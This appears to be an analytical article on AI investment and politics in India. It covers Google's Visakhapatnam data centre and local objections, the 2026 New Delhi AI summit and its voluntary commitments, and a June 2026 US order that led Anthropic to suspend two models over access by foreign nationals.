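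A gigawatt is the planned power supply, and the chips first installed there may use far less. Yotta's figures for a 120-megawatt site in Delhi are $750 million for construction and $7.5 billion for chips and networking. At those prices, a full gigawatt would cost nearly $70 billion. Google designs many of its own chips and pays less for them, and its partners may bear some of the cost, but $15 billion still looks like enough for only the buildings, cables and a first portion of the computers.

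Google broke ground in April 2026, according to Deshmukh's (2026) *Google、ヴィシャーカーパトナムに1GWのAIハブ*, a Japanese blog summary of Smith's interview with Business Standard. In early August earthmovers were at work below a terraced hillside stripped to red earth, according to AsiaOne's *Google's $19b India data centre project battles water, wildlife concerns* (2026), a Reuters report whose headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars. In October excavators were still clearing forest and farmland. So a year after the announcement, construction is under way but the project has no working compute.

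Google expects to open the first phase in 2028. N. Chandrababu Naidu, the state's chief minister and an ally of Modi, said on 12 November that the data centre would be completed and inaugurated on 15 August 2028, India's Independence Day (Aruna, 2026, *Google Data Centre To Be Inaugurated On August 15, 2028*). In late August 2026, Smith estimated that the first phase would take another 24 to 30 months, so Naidu's date is at the early end of that range. Naidu must mean only the first phase, because Smith expected the whole project to take about five years.

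### Objections in Visakhapatnam

Water is the main complaint. The city of 2.5 million people needs 480 million litres a day but receives 410 million, according to government figures, and rationing is common. Jal Biradari, a local group, has taken the state to its high court, arguing that the project will strain a nearby reservoir. The Human Rights Forum, a campaign group, has filed three cases at India's environmental court and wants the work halted.

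Google agrees that water is scarce. Smith said the company chose air cooling because its own assessment "pointed to pressure on the local watershed". The state says the data centres will use neither the nearby reservoir nor any water meant for homes or villages. If both do as they say, the project should need little water for its size. But the non-profit Green Visakha says the state has promised a "guaranteed" water supply for 20 years, and residents can fairly ask why an air-cooled site would need it.

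Air cooling usually takes more electricity than evaporating water. Google says it pays for the grid upgrades it needs and plans new clean-energy projects in the area, but it does not publish how much power each site uses. The state plans six nuclear plants of 1.2 gigawatts each. Nuclear plants in India have often taken a decade or more to build, so these are unlikely to be running when the data centre opens.

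The site covers 600 acres. Chandala Sadamma, a farmer, received more than $82,000 for two acres of mango and cashew trees and told the news agency AFP that seeing the land now made her feel like crying. The state said it was also building new homes for people who had lived there, according to The New Indian Express' *Google faces backlash against India data centre* (2026). At the price Sadamma received, the whole site would cost about $25 million, less than 0.2 per cent of Google's investment. The company and the state could afford to be more generous to the people who had to move.

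The site is also 860 metres from a wildlife sanctuary with leopards and pangolins. The state replied that this is farther than the law requires, and Google promised to reduce the noise. Activists want a moratorium on new data centres in Andhra Pradesh until independent environmental and social studies are made public. Smith said that independent assessments take place 12 to 24 months before a project begins, but this doesn't address the demand that residents be able to read them.

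The promise of up to 188,000 jobs, reported by Reuters, deserves some scepticism. Smith said that a typical Google data centre employs about 4,200 construction workers a year while it is being built and then hundreds of specialists, each supporting nine other jobs nearby. Even if each of the three planned campuses had 1,000 specialists, there would be 30,000 permanent jobs, including those nearby. The larger figure must be based on a much looser definition of employment.

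### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft and Amazon made bigger pledges two months after Google's. On 9 December 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, met Modi and announced $17.5 billion for cloud and AI infrastructure, skills and operations in India over four years, or about $4.4 billion a year. In January 2025 he had met Modi a day before announcing $3 billion. Investments this large take time to plan, so Microsoft must have made most of its decision before each meeting. The meetings may still have influenced when it announced the money and how large a total it presented.

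The next day, at its own business conference in New Delhi, Amazon said it would invest more than $35 billion in India by 2030. That total covers all its Indian operations, including shopping and deliveries, so only part of it will go to AI. It was the largest of the three promises, and Amazon made it without a publicised meeting between its chief executive and Modi.

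## Dario Amodei, Arthur Mensch and the February 2026 summit in New Delhi

Anthropic has announced no investment in India on the scale of Google's, Microsoft's or Amazon's, but its head, Dario Amodei, talks about the dangers of AI more than most of his competitors do. In June 2026, Anthropic's foreign customers learned that the US government could suddenly cut them off from an American company's best models.

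### Amodei's meeting with Modi, October 2025

Amodei met Modi in New Delhi on 11 October 2025, in the same week that Anthropic announced plans for an office in Bengaluru. According to the readout from Modi's office (PMINDIA, 2025), they discussed the company's expansion and the growing use of its tools. Use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had risen fivefold in India since June. Modi spoke of "human-centric and responsible" innovation and hoped the partnership would help education, health care and agriculture. According to the readout, Amodei appreciated India's "proactive approach to AI policy". The government didn't release its AI guidelines until the following month, so he was presumably praising the general direction of its policy.

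Amodei's own post gave the same fivefold figure and named the same three sectors. He added that how India uses AI in them would be "essential in shaping the future of AI", according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Meets PM Modi* (2025). That story says the two men met to discuss India's role in "responsible AI", but Amodei's post doesn't use the word "responsible". Neither man publicly mentioned misuse of AI or loss of control over it, which are among Amodei's usual subjects, though he may have raised them privately.

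Neither side gave the number of Indian users behind the fivefold rise. Claude Code had launched only in May, and Anthropic's *Expanding global operations to India* put the tool's worldwide growth at more than tenfold in its first three months. The periods don't match exactly, but India may well have been growing no faster than other countries. India's rank in consumer use of Claude, already second behind the United States, is a better sign of its importance to the company.

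Anthropic's India office opened on 16 February 2026, as promised, under Irina Ghose, the managing director for India. The company announced that its annualised revenue in India had doubled since October but did not give the figure. It also listed many partnerships, some of them small. Pratham, an education charity, was testing a Claude-based exam practice tool with 1,500 students in 20 schools and planned to reach 100 schools by the end of 2026. Adalat AI, a legal non-profit, launched a WhatsApp helpline that uses Claude to update people on their court cases, of which India has 50 million pending.

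### Modi's speeches at the summit

The office opened on the first day of the India AI Impact Summit, which ran until 20 February. The summit was the fourth in a series that began in 2023 at Bletchley Park in Britain, where governments discussed whether advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence. By New Delhi the organisers had shifted their focus to "diffusion, adoption, and development outcomes", Singh writes in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* links the change to a fear in much of the world of being shut out of AI, which Modi had also talked about in Paris.

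In his speech on 19 February, Modi presented a "vision" called MANAV, the Hindi word for human, whose letters stand for moral and ethical systems, accountable governance, national sovereignty, accessible and inclusive AI, and valid and legitimate systems. He said accountable governance meant "transparent rules and robust oversight", though his ministers were still arguing that India needed no AI law. He wanted AI that is safe for children, and labels showing which content is AI-generated, much like the nutrition labels on food. He compared AI to nuclear power, which can destroy or help.

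According to PMINDIA's *PM's address at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), Modi also criticised countries and companies that treat AI as a "strategic asset" and develop it in secret. He said India thinks differently, because millions of young people can make open code better and safer. Several of his guests, including Altman and Amodei, run companies that keep their best models closed. Modi's argument works well for ordinary software, where anyone who finds a bug can fix it. It is weaker for a very capable model, because anyone who downloads it can also remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take it back.

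Modi divided the world into people who see fear in AI and people who see fortune in it, and put India in the second group. Yet at a session with other leaders the same day, he brought up the "paper clip problem", a thought experiment in which a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips uses up the world's resources. People who fear AI often use this example. Modi concluded from it that humans must always set the direction.

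At that session Modi also told AI companies to care about purpose as well as profit, and asked them to keep their safety rules in a "glass box", where outsiders can see and verify them, according to narendramodi.in's *Prime Minister Narendra Modi takes part in Leaders' Plenary Session* (2026). This was his most specific request to the frontier companies, though he did not say who would verify the rules.

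### Amodei's keynote and the photograph

Amodei was much blunter in New Delhi in February than in his post about the October meeting. He told the summit that AI models were a small number of years from surpassing "the cognitive capabilities of most humans for most things". He worried about models acting on their own, misuse by individuals and governments, and people losing their jobs. He said India had "an absolutely central role" in both the opportunities and the risks, partly because it is the largest democracy and partly because poorer countries often copy technology that India tries first. He offered to work with India on testing models for safety and security risks, and to share data on how AI affects employment. dig.watch's *Keynote-Dario Amodei* (2026) has the transcript.

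Modi then invited 13 technology leaders on stage. He took Altman's hand on one side and Sundar Pichai's on the other, and gestured for everyone to join hands and raise them. Altman and Amodei, standing next to each other, raised their fists instead. Altman later said he "didn't know what was happening" (O'Brien, 2026, *How Modi's AI handholding moment backfired*). Amodei had left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, and earlier that month Anthropic had run television commercials mocking OpenAI's plans for advertising.

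### What the companies promised

The photograph followed the announcement of the voluntary New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. *The Big Picture* (2026), an account of the summit by the consultancy The Asia Group, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Cohere among the companies that joined. It also lists four Indian developers, Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket, but not Mistral AI.

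The companies promised to do two things:

- **Publish data on use.** They will release statistics, drawn from anonymised and aggregated data, on how people use their AI systems. Governments are meant to use these to understand the effects on jobs, skills and the economy. The deadline is the next summit, which Switzerland will host in Geneva in 2027.
- **Test in more languages.** They will work on better ways to evaluate AI in different languages and cultures, especially ones that existing tests neglect. Kumar (2026), in *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?*, describes the planned tools and benchmarks as "flexible".

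None of the published summaries contains a promise about severe risks. The companies did not promise to test for dangerous abilities, hold back a model that fails such a test or report accidents. At the Seoul summit in 2024, several of the same companies had promised to define the point at which a model would be too dangerous to release. The New Delhi commitments leave those earlier promises unchanged.

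The commitments also required little of Anthropic, which was already publishing statistics on AI and jobs and had announced work on Indian-language tests three days earlier. But the commitment on languages is useful to India, since Anthropic itself says that models still perform better in English. Companies are expected to report their progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary scheme that began with the G7 countries. The deadline for the statistics is in 2027, so nobody can yet say whether the companies have met their commitments.

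Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, complained that child safety, national security and loss of control were "discussed in the corridors with greater urgency than ever" but missing from the official outcome. The computer scientist Stuart Russell was more positive, saying "That there were any commitments at all is a good sign", and hoped they would lead to binding international agreements. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) quotes both. The New Delhi Declaration is a separate, non-binding text on inclusive AI that 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, initially adopted.

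Some policymakers told Nolan that the event felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic gathering. Vaishnaw, the IT minister, said he expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years. Two Indian groups made the largest pledges. Reliance promised $110 billion over seven years, and Adani promised $100 billion by 2035. If spread evenly, these pledges would bring in only about $50 billion in two years. The pledges by Google, Microsoft and Amazon are smaller and also run for several years, so Vaishnaw's two-year forecast was probably too high.

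### A disorganised summit

More than 500,000 people attended, according to The Asia Group, and the organisers struggled to cope. Police closed roads for important visitors, leaving other speakers in traffic for hours. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, had to present his international report on AI safety over a blurry video link. On the first day, exhibitors had to leave the hall around midday because Modi was coming, and one founder's devices were stolen while he was out, though police later recovered them. Staff of an Indian university showed off a Chinese robot dog as their own invention. *Inside India's AI Impact Summit* (Nolan, 2026) describes these and other problems. Bill Gates withdrew hours before his speech, and Jensen Huang had already cancelled.

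In the week before the summit, the authorities forcibly evicted homeless people living along Mathura Road in Delhi, according to The Wire's *'Narendra Modi Suddenly Telling Everyone to Hold Hands'* (2026).

The summit's organisation became a party-political issue only in June, when a Bloomberg interviewer asked Amodei why he and Altman had not held hands. He answered that the summit was "extremely disorganised", that someone had changed the order in which they stood, and that Modi had suddenly told everyone to hold hands. He added that he was "not saying anything bad about India in particular", because all summits with heads of state are like that.

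Politicians from Congress, the main opposition party, shared the clip. One of them, Abhishek Singhvi, said the summit had been for "Artificial Image Management". Amit Malviya, who runs the technology department of Modi's party, the BJP, accused the "India-loathing Congress ecosystem" of circulating an edited video that left out Amodei's qualification, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls India's AI Summit 'disorganized'* (Sunil, 2026). Malviya had a point about the missing context, but Amodei's qualification was that other summits are just as bad, which did not retract his criticism of this one.

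### The cutoff of June 2026

India had a bigger problem with Anthropic than the hand-holding the parties were arguing about. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral AI, had described the danger in his keynote at the February summit. He argued that every government, hospital and public institution that runs on AI needs access to "the turn-on and turn-off button", and should not depend on a supplier that could withdraw at any moment. Mistral sells an alternative to American AI, so Mensch had an interest in making this argument.

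Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, gave the opposite advice at the same summit. He said that "complete technological self-containment is unrealistic for any country" and that countries should build on American technology. On 20 February India joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance that aims to make supply chains for chips and AI less dependent on China.

Then, in the second week of June, the US Commerce Department cited national security and ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside and outside the United States, from using its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it had received no details, but it believed officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that involved asking the model to read a particular body of code and find its flaws. Anthropic had no way to block only foreign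 nationals, so it shut both models down for everyone for almost three weeks, according to Lakshmi T (2026), in *Explained*. Some customers switched to Chinese models, and one start-up, Lindy, moved all its Claude traffic to DeepSeek.

The order affected India along with many other countries and was not aimed at it. But the Indian government wanted to build models such as Claude into public services, and it had just joined Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic lets selected organisations use a restricted model to look for security flaws. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the IT ministry, raised the matter in Washington, where he was attending a Pax Silica summit. "We can't have abrupt cutoffs," he said on 25 June, according to ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026). By his account, the Americans explained how they would ensure that "for trusted partners,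 access will not be an issue".

Krishnan put it differently to Seth (2026), in *US assures India over AI 'kill switch'*, saying that "access to technology, once it is provided, will not be cut off" and adding, "I think that was an assurance". This assurance offers little protection, because Krishnan is the only named source for it, he sounded unsure, and neither report mentions a written agreement. It also leaves the US government free to decide who counts as a trusted partner and to withhold a new model from foreigners. Krishnan said American officials were considering a review of models before their release. When the shutdown ended, the US government restored access to Mythos 5 only for selected American organisations, as Lakshmi T reported in August.

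Keeping data in India would not have helped. Anthropic now serves Indian customers from computers it rents from Amazon in India, which is useful for banks because the central bank requires payment data to stay in the country. But Anthropic still controls the models and has to obey American orders. India would be safer with a model it can run without the developer's help, even if it is somewhat worse.

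### Modi and Mensch, June 2026

Mistral publishes many of its models for anyone to download, and a downloaded model keeps working whatever its maker or a foreign government decides. Modi met Mensch in Paris on 18 June 2026, while Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were offline, but there is no evidence that he was looking for a replacement. He had come to France for the G7 summit and was due to speak at VivaTech, a large Paris technology fair. He also met the heads of the train maker Alstom and the materials company Saint-Gobain on the trip.

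In posts carried by IANS, the foreign ministry's spokesperson reported that Mensch was interested in working with India and its companies, and that Modi had highlighted the opportunities in the country's AI ecosystem. The spokesperson did not mention the American order. The posts also reported that the heads of Alstom and Saint-Gobain had both shared plans for further investment in India. Mensch apparently had no such plans to share, since the ministry would very likely have reported them.

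### Anthropic's Indian lab

Anthropic kept expanding in India after the cutoff. It appointed a head of applied AI for the country in August, and its recent partners there include the IT services companies HCL Tech and Hexaware, according to La República's *Anthropic lanzará un laboratorio de IA aplicada en India* (2026). On 3 December 2026 it announced an "applied frontier AI lab", due to start work in early 2027. A small team of local engineers will work with central and state government agencies, research institutions and non-profits in areas such as access to public services, cyber defence, and help for health workers, farmers and teachers in their own languages. "We're starting small," said Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, as quoted in Prokerala's *Anthropic to open applied frontier AI lab in India in early 2027* (2026).

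The lab's engineers, in Bengaluru and Delhi, will use Anthropic's existing frontier models, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic to Open an Applied Frontier AI Lab in India*. They will not build new ones. The lab could make Claude more useful to Indians, but it will make public services more dependent on a model that the US government can switch off.

Anthropic describes the lab as the next step in its existing work with the government, including CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic To Set Up Applied Frontier AI Lab in India* (2026). That work is about defending Indian computer systems, whereas in February Amodei offered joint testing of AI models. Cuéllar met Krishnan and the foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, who wrote afterwards that they had discussed "the importance of trusted partnerships", according to Prokerala's *Discussed immense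 potential of technology collaborations* (2026). Jaishankar did not say whether they had discussed the June cutoff.

### Calls to slow down

In September 2026 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he argued that competition could push companies to develop powerful models faster than people can assess and control them. His call for slower development fits badly with Modi's enthusiasm for AI. Altman supported Amodei. President Trump said he would not "stifle growth", according to Open Magazine's *Trump to Meet AI Leaders as Amodei, Altman Call for Slower Development* (2026).

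No reply from Modi or his ministers has turned up in the coverage of these calls or of Cuéllar's visit, though they may have replied elsewhere. Vaishnaw came closest in October, when he called for an AI law, but in the reported remarks he took no position on how fast AI should be developed. Modi could support a slowdown without giving up much of what he wants, because Amodei's proposal concerns the development of new frontier models, and India could keep expanding the use of existing ones.
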